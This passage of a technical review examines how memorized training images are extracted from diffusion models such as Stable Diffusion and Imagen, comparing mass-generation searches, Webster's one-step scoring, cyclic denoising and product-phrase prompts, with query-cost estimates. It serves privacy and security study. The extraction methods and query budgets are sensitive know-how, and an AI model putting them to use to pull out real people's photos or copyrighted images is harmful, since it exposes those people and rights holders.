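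The selection also affects what the study can show about duplication. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, counted as images within a distance of 0.1. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, because the search started with highly duplicated images. Still, 100 copies among 160 million images is less than one in a million, so an image can be a tiny part of the training data and remain extractable.

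### Imagen and images without duplicates

The researchers repeated the search on Imagen, a text-to-image model that Google had not released. Imagen has two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion. They again generated 500 pictures per prompt, but used only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, and identified 23 images as memorized.

Imagen's rate of 2.3% comes from its top 1,000 prompts and Stable Diffusion's from its top 350,000, so a fair comparison should use the same cut-off for both models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen's rate is far higher. However, if all 107 of Stable Diffusion's copies had come from its top 1,000 prompts, which is unlikely, its rate there would be 10.7%, more than four times Imagen's.

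A second experiment supports the researchers' conclusion better. Reproducing an image that occurs only once in the training data is a greater privacy risk than reproducing a duplicated one, so they looked for outliers, images unlike anything else in the data. They scored each training image by its average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space and tried to extract those with the highest scores. Imagen reproduced 3 of its top 500, and each of the three occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its top 10,000, compared with the roughly 60 expected at Imagen's rate.

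Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset. The two models differ in all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Small models without captions

To study memorization under more controlled conditions, the researchers trained 16 diffusion models that don't take prompts, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. They generated 65,536 pictures from each model, about a million in total, and compared them with the training images using the relative distance described earlier. They found copies of 1,280 different images, or 2.5% of the collection. An outsider without the training data could not have made this comparison, so it was a test of what the models had memorized, not a realistic attack.

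Extraction also finds only part of what a model retains. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues tested *membership inference*, which uses a model's prediction errors to judge whether it was trained on a given image. The method requires white-box access and a set of comparison models. It correctly identified about 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Most training images therefore left a detectable trace, even though the models never reproduced them.

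"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" compared existing diffusion models with GANs by generating a million images from each. The two diffusion models yielded 232 and 301 training images, and the five GANs between 49 and 150. The GANs copied less, but they did copy, so Gizmodo's report that GANs "do not have the same problem" is too strong. A separate comparison found that a GAN and the diffusion models had memorized 244 of the same images, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

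### Searching without the training captions

Because these copies were generated from known captions, ordinary users might never encounter them. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* instead tried generic descriptions based on product categories from online shops. It also looked for cliques, but compared CLIP embeddings instead of pixels, so pictures could be grouped despite differences in zoom, colour or pattern. This suits template copies much better than the tiled distance does. The researchers traced many of the repeated pictures to images on the web, including some that show real people. For two of them, they also identified the original LAION captions, which their prompts had not contained.

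Sharma and Martiniani search for memorized images without using prompts. They add a large amount of noise to a picture, have Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeat the cycle on the result. Most pictures change from one cycle to the next, but some return almost unchanged, and these are candidates for memorized images. One run of 10,000 cycles began with an unrelated photograph and stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. It later reached a second room, with a white couch. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites, which use them as backdrops for different artworks. A follow-up study by Somepalli's group had already traced both scenes to duplicated LAION images. The method needs neither captions nor training data, but the attacker must be able to add noise to a picture and restart the denoising partway, which an ordinary image service may not allow.

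## Extraction from a single denoising step

The search by Nasr and colleagues was hard to repeat because few people can afford to generate 175 million images. Webster, of the University of Caen in France, wanted a method that runs on consumer machines, and released the code and prompts so that others could check the results. The method relies on copies of training images already being visible after a single denoising step, which was observed in a small-scale repeat of the earlier search.

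### A sharp picture from pure noise

Webster shows this with three prompts. With the first, which leads to an exact copy, one step turns the noise into a clear version of the training image, and one step from new noise gives the same picture. The second leads to a template copy and also produces a clear scene after one step. The third is an ordinary prompt, and one step produces only a strong blur.

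One would expect a single large denoising step to produce a blur, the average of many possible pictures. The noise contains no information about any particular training image, so if the first step produces a sharp copy of one, the network must have identified that image from the prompt alone.

The formula for adding noise shows how accurate the network has to be. Solving it for the clean image gives the network's first estimate of the finished picture:

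estimated image = (noisy image − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

Here a is the value of the noise schedule at the first step, close to 0. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* compares this estimate with the training image x:

‖estimated image − x‖² = ((1 − a) / a) · ‖ε − predicted noise‖²

The last factor is the training error for this image and its caption. Because a is so small, the fraction in front of it is large. If a were 0.005, for example, the fraction would be 199, and an average squared error of 0.005 in the predicted noise would become about 1 in the estimated image. If the values in the latent also have a variance of about 1, an error of that size leaves little of the image. A sharp copy therefore requires an almost perfect noise prediction for this one pair. (The equation applies to a training image with noise added. The paper extends the result to pure noise as an approximation,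 which improves as a approaches 0.)

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 prompts from Webster's list and 20 seeds per prompt. For 135 prompts, at least one generated image had an SSCD similarity score above 0.7 with the training image paired with the prompt. The network's first estimates for these prompts were closer to the training images than for the other 311. When the network received no prompt, its first estimate was close to the average of the training data.

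### The white-box score

To search for such prompts automatically, Webster measures how far one step changes pure noise:

DCS(c) = ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖²

DCS stands for denoising confidence score. The starting noise is ε, and σ scales it to the level that the sampler expects. D(σε, c) is the network's estimate of the clean latent for caption c. A high DCS means that the step changed the noise a lot, which suggests that the caption leads to a copied training image.

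It isn't obvious that a sharp picture should score higher than a blur, since both are very different from noise. Multiplying out the square makes the reason clearer:

DCS(c) = σ²‖ε‖² − 2σ(ε · D) + ‖D‖²

The first term is the same for every caption if they all start from the same noise. The last term measures the strength of the estimated picture. It is smaller for a blur than for a sharp picture, because a blur averages many pictures and their light and dark areas partly cancel out.

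The middle term measures how closely the estimate follows the noise. With an ordinary prompt, chance patterns in the noise influence the estimate, so ε · D tends to be positive and subtracting it lowers the score. A memorized picture stays the same whatever the noise, so ε · D is close to zero on average. Both effects give memorized prompts higher scores. But the score doesn't use any training image, so a caption that reliably produces a high-contrast picture might score high without copying.

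The attack requires slightly less access than the label "white-box" suggests. Webster points out that the attacker needs to know the starting noise but not the network's parameters. For a model like Stable Diffusion, the attacker also needs the encoder that compresses images, to turn the one-step picture back into a latent and compare it with the noise.

### The black-box score

The second score uses only finished pictures. The attacker can submit captions, vary the seed and set the number of denoising steps to one. Many image services may not offer the last option, although Webster notes that Midjourney did.

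Checking whether several pictures from the same prompt look alike, as Nasr and colleagues did with finished pictures, works badly after one step. Wen, Liu and colleagues tried it with four pictures per prompt in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024). They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After one step, the AUC was 0.520 for tiled pixel distance and 0.537 for SSCD. After all 50 steps, it was 0.878 for SSCD. The one-step results are probably poor because blurs from different seeds resemble one another even when the prompt is an ordinary one.

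Webster looks at edges instead, because a blur has few of them. The edge consistency score is

ECS(c) = ‖ [ (1/J) · Σ_j Edge(Gen(c, r_j, T = 1)) ≥ γ ] ‖²

Gen(c, r_j, T = 1) is the picture the model generates from caption c and seed r_j in one step. The Edge function, which can be a standard image filter such as the Sobel filter, marks each pixel with 1 if the brightness changes sharply there and 0 if it does not. The program averages the J edge maps to get the share of pictures that have an edge at each pixel. It then sets the pixel to 1 if this share is at least γ and to 0 otherwise. The squared length of an image made of zeros and ones is the number of ones, so the score counts the pixels where enough seeds produce an edge. A high score means that the same outlines appear across many seeds.

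The following invented example uses four seeds, a strip of six pixels and γ = 0.75. The prompt is a memorized one:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seed 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share with an edge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

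Pixels 1, 3 and 4 reach the threshold, so the score is 3. Suppose an ordinary prompt gives four blurry images, with an edge at pixel 2 under two seeds and at pixel 5 under one. The shares are 0.5 and 0.25, both below the threshold, so the score is 0.

Webster used four seeds (J = 4) and writes that the threshold γ should be proportional to J. But the formula already divides by J, so a fixed share such as 0.75 would work for any number of seeds. γ would have to grow with J only if the program summed the edge maps instead of averaging them.

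The edge score also works better for template copies than the tiled distance does. Even if a carpet changes colour from seed to seed, the outlines of the sofa, window and carpet stay in the same places and still count towards the score.

### From two million captions to a short list

Webster started with captions of heavily duplicated images, as Nasr and colleagues had. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023), an earlier paper by Webster and three colleagues, had identified the duplicates. They compressed the images' CLIP embeddings so that they could search the whole collection, and found about 700 million duplicates, with an estimated precision of 91%. Webster later reported that about 500 million of these were identical files. The earlier paper also showed that generating pictures for only the most duplicated images was a way to find further copies with little computation.

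For the new search, Webster computed the white-box score on Stable Diffusion 1 for the captions of the two million most duplicated images. This took two million network evaluations, one per caption. Webster then ran the edge test on the 30,000 captions with the highest scores, using four seeds and one step per seed, which took another 120,000 evaluations. Webster estimates that the edge test needs 2,000 times fewer evaluations per caption than generating 500 full pictures.

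In an optional last stage, Webster generated 500 full pictures for each of the highest-ranked captions and checked whether too many were nearly the same, as in the earlier search. This takes a lot of computation per caption, but it is practical if the short list contains only the best candidates.

On Stable Diffusion 1, the "black-box" test was therefore not a black-box attack, because it ranked captions that a white-box score had already selected from the same model. Even four evaluations per caption would have taken too much computation for two million captions. Webster acknowledges this, but argues that finding copies among the 30,000 is still a strong sign that the edge test works, since a random pick would succeed only about 1% of the time. This is a fair argument for using the edge score to rank likely candidates, but it doesn't show how well the score would perform on an unfiltered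 list, where captions that produce copies would be much rarer. Selecting captions with an open model and then trying them on a different one is closer to a real black-box attack.

The search also has to start from a list of captions. Ma and colleagues object that such methods can't determine whether an arbitrary image is memorized. A photographer checking whether a model has memorized a particular picture learns little if its caption isn't on the list, or if a different prompt triggers the copy.

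### The copies found and the false alarms

For Stable Diffusion 1, Webster reports 71 exact copies, 37 retrieval copies and 45 template copies, 153 in all. Webster describes the number of exact copies as similar to the 107 images that Nasr and colleagues found. It is a third lower, but the exact and retrieval copies together come to 108. The closeness of the two totals is partly luck, because the studies used different thresholds and searched different numbers of captions. It is still good evidence that one step per caption can find about as many whole-image copies as 500 full generations. The template copies add to what Nasr and colleagues found.

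Webster compares the scores by precision, the share of selected captions that lead to copies. Each curve shows how precision changes as the selection expands from the highest-ranked captions and takes in more copies. The white-box score was much more precise than the edge score. Adding the 500 full generations to the edge test also made it much more precise. The curves count some copies more than once, because several captions can lead to the same picture.

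The edge score did badly even among its top-ranked pictures, which an attacker would check first. Webster found that some of these were "adversarial" to the method, particularly textures and pictures that were mostly background.

Textures are probably a problem because the formula counts all matching edges, including those that match by chance. Suppose that half of the pixels in a picture of gravel count as edges, and that their positions vary randomly with the seed. The probability that a given pixel is an edge in at least three of four pictures is then 5/16, or about 31%. A true copy may have edges at only 10% of its pixels, so even if these are in the same places every time, its score is only about a third as high as the gravel's. Plain backgrounds need a different explanation. Perhaps a simple outline or border recurs in the same place even though the picture isn't a copy.

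The curves don't show how many copies the search missed. Webster labelled only the highest-ranked candidates, because labelling the output of two million captions was impractical. If a copy takes shape later in denoising, its caption may have a low score after one step, in which case Webster wouldn't have checked it.

### A second test of the first step

Wen and colleagues provide further evidence that the first step is informative, using a different score. They measure the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt:

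score = ‖prediction with the prompt − prediction with an empty prompt‖

Webster's white-box score measures the whole change that the step makes to the noise, including the part that would occur with any prompt. Wen and colleagues subtract that part and keep only the effect of the words. Classifier-free guidance multiplies this same difference.

They tested the score on Webster's 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and on 2,000 others from LAION, two further collections and randomly generated strings. With one seed and one step, the score took 0.2 seconds and had an AUC of 0.960. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts, it detected 76% of Webster's. With four seeds, the AUC rose to 0.990 and the detection rate to 91.2%.

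These results probably overstate somewhat how well the one-step score works. The prompts were listed because they scored high after one step in Webster's search, so another one-step score should do well on them. The list probably omits copies that emerge only in later steps, so the test can't measure how often a one-step score misses them. Wen and colleagues also assumed that none of the 2,000 other prompts was memorized.

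The listed prompts' scores, averaged over all 50 steps, formed two groups. Wen and colleagues attribute this to template copies, which often scored slightly lower than exact copies because only part of the picture is memorized. A cut-off that works well for exact copies could therefore miss some template copies. Wen and colleagues did not test the edge score.

### What others can repeat

Webster released code for running the search and verifying the reported copies, along with all the extracted prompts. The list for Stable Diffusion 1 contains 500 prompts, each with a label and the web address of the captioned image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* divides them into 86 exact, 30 retrieval and 229 template cases, plus 155 for which Webster identified no copy. The discrepancy in Kim and No's figures therefore comes from their count of template cases, which should be 229, not 219. Their total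 of 345 labelled prompts is correct.

The released labels don't match the 71, 37 and 45 copies in Webster's paper, which doesn't explain the difference. Repeats probably account for most of it, because dozens of Shaw Floors captions can produce the same room. The cleaned list in *From Modes to Memories* has 70 exact copies, close to Webster's 71. But repeats can't explain why the release has fewer retrieval cases than Webster's paper.

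The 155 unlabelled prompts are candidates for which Webster's rules produced no match, so the release does not contain 500 confirmed copies. Many later studies nevertheless use all 500 as memorized examples, as Mahajan and colleagues still did in 2026.

Anyone with the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can run these prompts for one step and see whether a sharp picture appears. Comparing the result with the training image is harder, because the release only links to the images, and some links no longer work. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) still had images for 454 of the 500 prompts. *Webster Memorized GT Images*, a collection on Hugging Face, has only 351 because the links to the other 149 were dead, according to its page.

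The loss is less serious than it looks from these numbers. "How Diffusion Models Memorize" filled gaps from a mirror, accepting an image only if its number, prompt and web address matched the original entry. It obtained 446 images, including those for all 345 labelled prompts. The 54 missing images all belonged to unlabelled prompts.

Repeating the whole search requires the duplicate data as well as the list of prompts. The data and the code that produced them are public, so another researcher can select heavily duplicated captions in the same way. Identifying retrieval and template copies also requires a searchable index of LAION.

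Webster removed false exact matches by hand, which was feasible because so few pictures passed the threshold, and also judged which template cases to keep. Two people running the same code could therefore get somewhat different counts. Webster suggests that object detection could automate the choice of template cases by checking whether the part of the picture that has to match contains an object.

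## How many queries an extraction needs

The number of queries an extraction needs depends mostly on what the searcher knows beforehand. Someone who has a prompt that gives the same copy with every seed needs to generate only a few pictures. Nasr and colleagues had 350,000 candidate captions for Stable Diffusion and didn't know which would work, so they made 175 million queries to extract 107 images, or about 1.6 million per image. On Imagen they made 500,000 queries and found 23 images, or about 22,000 per image.

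These averages depend heavily on how far down the list of captions a search goes. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the mass-generation search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only the 500 most duplicated captions. They generated 500 pictures per caption, 250,000 in total, and recovered five or seven distinct images, depending on the sampler. That is 36,000 to 50,000 queries per image, at least 30 times fewer than in the original search. The model version and samplers also differed, but the shorter list is probably the main reason.

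Mei and colleagues then steered the model towards its training data. At some of the denoising steps, their program estimates the finished picture and computes a reconstruction error, which tends to be lower for training images. It then adjusts the predicted noise to reduce this error. With the same number of generated pictures, this method recovered 27 training images, one for about every 9,300 queries. But it requires white-box access, and each query takes more computation because of the extra network evaluations. The paper's figures for copies per minute are hard to believe, since they imply that one GPU generated 250,000 unguided pictures in about two and a half hours.

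Longer searches also find fewer new training images per generated picture, because the model keeps producing the same copies. On CIFAR-10, the steered search recovered 26 training images from 16,384 generated pictures and 141 from 131,072, which is 5.4 times as many images from eight times as many pictures.

### Webster's 2,000-fold saving

Webster's search ranks captions after a single denoising step, so it produces few complete pictures and is better measured in network evaluations. Webster calculates the saving per caption as

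500 × 16 / 4 = 2,000

Here 500 is the number of pictures per caption in the earlier search, 16 is an assumed number of steps per picture, and 4 is the number of evaluations in the edge test. Webster calls 16 a conservative estimate and notes that Nasr and colleagues used 50 steps. With 50 steps, the earlier search needs 500 × 50 / 4 = 6,250 times as many evaluations as the edge test. The white-box score takes one evaluation per caption, which raises the ratio to 25,000. Guidance would double the evaluations for a complete picture, but the ratio would stay the same if the one-step test also used guidance.

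The whole search reduced computation by a factor of less than 25,000 because Webster tested more captions. Scoring two million captions once and 30,000 of them another four times takes 2.12 million evaluations. Generating 175 million pictures at 50 steps each takes 8.75 billion evaluations, about 4,100 times as many. Webster's search found 153 copies, so it took roughly 13,900 evaluations per copy, as much computation as generating 280 complete pictures without guidance.

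This total excludes the complete images needed to confirm a copy. Webster's optional last stage generates 500 of them per caption. At 50 evaluations per image, even 100 captions would take 100 × 500 × 50 = 2.5 million evaluations, more than the entire ranking.

Both studies also required a list of duplicated images to start from. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, consider this a major bottleneck, because it involved processing CLIP embeddings for 160 million images in one case and two billion in the other. Webster could reuse earlier results, but someone starting with a new dataset would have to do the processing first.

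### How many seeds one prompt needs

Suppose that a prompt produces a copy with probability p for each seed, independently of the other seeds. The probability that n queries all fail is (1 − p)^n. To get at least one copy with confidence q, the searcher needs

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.02 and q = 0.95, this gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3, so 149 queries.

One copy is enough for a searcher who has the training image and can compare the two. Without it, the searcher needs at least two generated pictures that match each other. The probability of getting fewer than two copies is

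(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1)

At p = 0.02, the probability of getting fewer than two copies first falls below 5% at 236 queries. The calculation assumes that any two copies are similar enough to count as a match, which may not be true of template copies.

A single match could also be a coincidence, so Nasr and colleagues required at least ten matching pictures out of 500. But this rule misses many prompts that produce copies only occasionally. If a prompt produces a copy with probability p = 0.02, the expected number of copies in 500 pictures is ten, and there is a 46% chance of getting nine or fewer and missing the prompt. The searcher would need about 780 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least ten copies.

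The table shows how quickly these numbers change with p:

| Probability of a copy per seed | Queries for one copy (95% confidence) | Queries for two copies (95% confidence) | Chance that the "10 of 500" rule misses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 97% |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 46% |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 3 | Practically 0 |

If a prompt has collapsed completely, the first two pictures match. If 90% of seeds produce the copy, four pictures include at least two copies 99.6% of the time. Two to four seeds are therefore enough to notice cross-seed collapse.

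An experiment in *The Null Is the Hard Part* supports the low number. It used 61 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy, and prompts that trigger them. The researchers compared the generated pictures with these images, and used ordinary captions to establish how much similarity to expect without copying. With one generated picture per training image, their test confirmed copying for an average of 31 of the 61. With two it confirmed 37, and more pictures did not raise the count.

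This test used the median similarity, so it identified images that the model copies most of the time. Another nine images failed the test but had at least one generated picture with an SSCD score above 0.5. For these nine, a median of 7% of the pictures scored above 0.5. At p = 0.07, a searcher needs 42 queries for one copy and 66 for two. These figures are rough because the researchers generated one picture from each of many prompts, so the 7% reflects differences between prompts as well as between seeds.

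The number of seeds also matters when researchers test a remedy. *Finding DoRI* (2025) counts an image as still memorized if at least one of ten seeds gives an SSCD score above 0.7. If a remedy cut the chance of a copy from 100% to 2% per seed, a test with ten seeds would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one copy.

### Finding the prompt is the main cost

Nasr and colleagues spent almost all of their 175 million queries on captions that yielded no training images. If each of the 107 images they extracted came from one caption, the productive captions account for 107 × 500 = 53,500 queries, or 0.03% of the total. If the researchers had known these captions in advance, and if all of them had collapsed completely, four pictures per caption, or 428 in all, would have been enough.

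Using four seeds per caption would reduce the search to 1.4 million queries. But a prompt with p = 0.02 would produce two copies among four pictures only about 0.2% of the time, so the search would miss nearly all such prompts.

A one-step test can narrow down the list and reduce the number of queries. With four seeds, Wen and colleagues' score detected 91.2% of known memorized prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If it performed equally well on the 350,000 captions, it would keep about 98 of the 107 that yield copies, along with 3,500 others. Generating 500 pictures for each of these would take 1.8 million queries, about a hundredth of the original number. The score would probably do somewhat worse on captions that had not been preselected by a one-step search.

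Hong and colleagues used the same score to search for prompts without any training captions. Their program masks one word of a sentence, and the language model BERT suggests replacements. The program computes the score for each resulting prompt and chooses one at random, with the probability

exp(score / K) / (sum of exp(score / K) over all candidates)

When K is small, the program nearly always chooses the highest-scoring word, while a larger K lets it try other words more often. It repeats this for other words in the sentence, gradually arriving at high-scoring prompts. The researchers then generated pictures from these prompts, used reverse image search to look for matches on the web, and checked the results by hand. The method requires white-box access, because the score uses the network's noise predictions.

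The search produced 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2, but far fewer distinct images. In a second stage, the program varied prompts it had already found. *The Null Is the Hard Part* could still retrieve the source images for 1,826 of the 3,000 prompts. Those prompts led to only 61 distinct images, about 30 prompts per image.

### Everyday product phrases

*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, revised in June 2026, describes a search that needs far fewer queries and doesn't require the training captions or access to the model's internal computations. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni based it on how print-on-demand shops make product pictures, by automatically pasting many designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt, a cushion or a furnished room. The captions of these pictures often contain the same product name, so a model can learn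 to associate the name with the photograph.

The researchers asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand sites likely to be in LAION, then collected product categories from March 2021 archives of those sites, shortly before LAION's last web data. This gave them 108 phrases, such as "Unisex T-Shirt". They added descriptions such as "Floral", "Galaxy" or "blue" and generated 25 to 50 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The added words varied the design, which made the parts that stayed the same easier to recognise.

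A segmentation network then removed the product area, where the design changes, and the program compared the rest using CLIP embeddings. Two pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 were enough to flag a candidate, a much looser rule than requiring ten near-identical pictures. The researchers also searched by eye because the segmentation missed some cases. They recognised some copies that had appeared only once by comparing them with pictures on the shops' websites.

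Forty-three of the 108 phrases produced at least one copied template. The researchers identified 67 templates in 11,400 pictures, or about one per 170 queries. The number of templates grew steadily as they added phrases, so they would probably have found more with a longer list.

Yarkoni and colleagues built on earlier work by Webster, who had traced template copies to online shops with the help of the training data. Their result therefore shows how few queries a search can need once someone has identified a productive type of prompt, but not that 170 queries would be enough for an arbitrary kind of image.

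Some of the templates include real people. For example, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, although it doesn't ask for anyone in particular. A user could easily assume the face is synthetic.

To find out whether ordinary users write such prompts, the researchers searched two public collections for their phrases. They found them in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts and 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts. They then generated new pictures from 35 short examples they had selected. Seven of the 15 Stable Diffusion prompts and eight of the 20 Midjourney prompts produced template copies.

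These rates are high, but they apply to short prompts chosen because they contain a product phrase. Even if half of all prompts with these phrases led to copies, that half would make up less than 0.1% of either collection. Other phrases may also trigger copies, so this is not an upper limit for the collections as a whole.

Detection methods that take little compute are less helpful with template copies. The researchers tested the attention-based method of Chen and colleagues on their own examples. It found 72% of the copies, but only 52% of the pictures it flagged were copies, so it can't replace comparing complete pictures in this kind of search.

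Phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced some copies on newer models, but fewer and less exact ones. Yarkoni and colleagues show examples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. With Midjourney, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" gave pictures that closely resembled the source but were no longer near-exact copies. Because these tests reused old phrases, they can show that some old templates persist, but they would miss images that only the newer models have memorized.

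### Cyclic denoising

Sharma and Martiniani's method of repeatedly adding and removing noise needs no prompt, but it requires control of the sampler. The main setting is the amplitude γ, the fraction of the full denoising process that each cycle repeats. Below about 0.4, Stable Diffusion 1.4 settled on plain colours, simple shapes or moving stripes. Medium amplitudes led to logos and website placeholder images, and higher ones to product photographs and furnished rooms. Near γ = 1, each cycle erases almost everything, so successive pictures are nearly independent, as in ordinary generation.

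Each run lasted 10,000 cycles. At γ = 0.86 and 50 steps for full denoising, a cycle takes 43 network evaluations and a run takes 430,000, enough to generate about 8,600 ordinary pictures without guidance. All the experiments, including many at low amplitudes that produced no recognisable copies, took less than 1,000 GPU-hours in total.

This isn't enough to calculate a reliable number of queries per copied image. The paper lists web sources for about a dozen recovered images but describes its examples as a selection. Sharma and Martiniani also did not measure what fraction of the memorized images a run finds. Different starting pictures led to the same images, so additional runs may often repeat earlier finds.

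Another experiment suggests that the method misses some images. Sharma and Martiniani used five prompts known to produce copies, ran the cycles until the copy appeared, then removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. The copy survived in four of five runs for "Ann Graham Lotz" and one other prompt, in one run for a third prompt, and in none for the other two. An unprompted search at that amplitude would probably miss the last two images, since it relies on copies staying stable without a prompt.

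### Comparing the totals

The table below starts with the searches that required the most prior knowledge. Counts are in complete queries where possible, but the count for Webster's ranking can only be given in network evaluations.

| Study and model | Known beforehand | Access | Cost | Yield | Kind of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Prompts and their training images | Black-box | 122 queries | 37 of 61 images on average | Similar by SSCD score |
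| Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | Black-box | 175 million queries | 107 images | Whole images, near-exact |
| Nasr and colleagues, Imagen | The 1,000 most duplicated prompts | Black-box | 500,000 queries | 23 images | Whole images, near-exact |
| Mei and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, without steering | The 500 most duplicated captions | Black-box | 250,000 queries | 5 or 7 images | Whole images, near-exact |
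| Mei and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with steering | The 500 most duplicated captions | White-box | 250,000 queries plus extra evaluations | 27 images | Whole images, near-exact |
| Webster, Stable Diffusion 1 | Captions of the two million most duplicated images | White-box | 2.12 million network evaluations, without confirmation | 153 copies | 71 exact, 37 retrieval, 45 template |
| Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 9,000 random training captions | Black-box | 9,000 queries | About 170 pictures | Repeated objects or backgrounds |
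| Yarkoni and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 108 product phrases | Black-box | 11,400 queries | 67 templates | Template copies |
| Hong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1 | No training captions | White-box | One-step scores for every candidate word | 3,000 prompts | Matches from a reverse image search |
| Sharma and Martiniani, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No prompts or captions | Control of the sampler | 10,000 cycles per run | About a dozen listed examples | Logos, product photographs, room templates |

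Ranking the rows by queries per copy would be misleading because the studies count copies differently. The ratio is 53 for Somepalli and colleagues and 1.6 million for Nasr and colleagues. But the 170 copies that Somepalli and colleagues count are generated pictures, several of which may repeat the same sofa, while the 107 that Nasr and colleagues count are distinct training images that the model reproduced almost entirely.

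Yarkoni and colleagues make a similar comparison, arguing that a template is worth more than a single copied image because it covers many variations. That is reasonable when estimating how often users might encounter copied content, but templates and whole images are still different units. Their comparison also lists Webster's search as 30,000 prompts with 500 variations each, which would be 15 million pictures, but Webster describes generating 500 pictures only for the most promising captions.

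The definition of a copy can change the result even within one experiment. *The Null Is the Hard Part* examined 1,826 pictures generated from Hong and colleagues' prompts. Only 39 were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced just five training images, or one for every 365 queries. With an SSCD threshold of 0.5, the number of training images copied rises to 39, or one for every 47 queries.

The choice of source image matters even more with Stable Diffusion 2. Comparing each picture only with its caption's own image confirmed no copies, although 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures copied a candidate image. When the researchers looked for the shared template instead, they found copying for 189 of 197 prompts. But the candidate images form only 56 families of similar images, so the number of successful prompts overstates the number of different scenes. A separate test found copying in 27 of the families.

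These differences are too small to explain Webster's advantage over mass generation. Webster's ranking took about 19,600 network evaluations per copied image, counting only the 108 exact and retrieval copies. Nasr and colleagues needed about 82 million at 50 steps, roughly 4,200 times as many. Webster's search took the equivalent of 280 pictures per copy, much closer to the 170 per template for Yarkoni and colleagues. The two studies confirmed template copies in different ways, so these last two figures can't show which search needs less computation.

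## What held up on other models and in later checks

Almost all the counts so far come from Stable Diffusion 1. Webster also looked for copies in five other models. Later researchers made the released prompts their standard test set, and some of these researchers then checked how reliable the prompts are.

### The same prompts on other models

Webster's results for all six models are as follows:

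| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Exact copies | Retrieval copies | Template copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 | 153 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 | 116 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 | 137 |

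The two models whose developers removed duplicates produced almost no exact copies but still produced many template copies, for reasons explained in the next section. Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but the paper's table lists four. Four is probably right, since Kim and No also count four in the released prompts for that model.

The models in the table were not tested equally thoroughly. Webster ran the edge test on Stable Diffusion 2 itself, but for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only checked the pictures produced by the highest-ranked prompts from Stable Diffusion 1. This finds copies the models have in common but misses any image that only the newer model has memorized, and there seem to be many of these. When Hong and colleagues later searched for prompts on each model, they found 51 copied images in DeepFloyd IF and 55 in Stable Diffusion 2, two to three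 times as many as Webster found.

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on smaller sets of pictures. OpenJourney's came from Midjourney. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, including whatever they retain of the original training images, and reduces the error only on the new pictures. If the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" isn't in the new data, nothing in the training specifically removes the portrait that goes with it.

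RealisticVision produced more exact copies than its parent (90 against 71) but fewer copies in total (137 against 153). Webster's conclusion that the problem is worse in RealisticVision therefore holds for exact copies but not for the total. Some pictures may have just crossed the threshold for exact copies while others stopped meeting the other two rules.

The Midjourney test was much weaker than the others. Webster entered about 100 prompts (500 according to the table's caption) by hand through the chat service Discord and varied the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared. The test produced 15 copies, a high rate, but the prompts were already known to work on another model, and Webster could try each one several times. The test shows that Midjourney v4 could reproduce images that are also in LAION, but not how often ordinary users received copies or how many images the model had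 memorized.

### The audit of the 500 prompts

Webster's list of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 became a benchmark because there was little else to use, although Webster did not intend it as one. Only 345 of the prompts have a copy label, and 86 of those labels are for exact copies.

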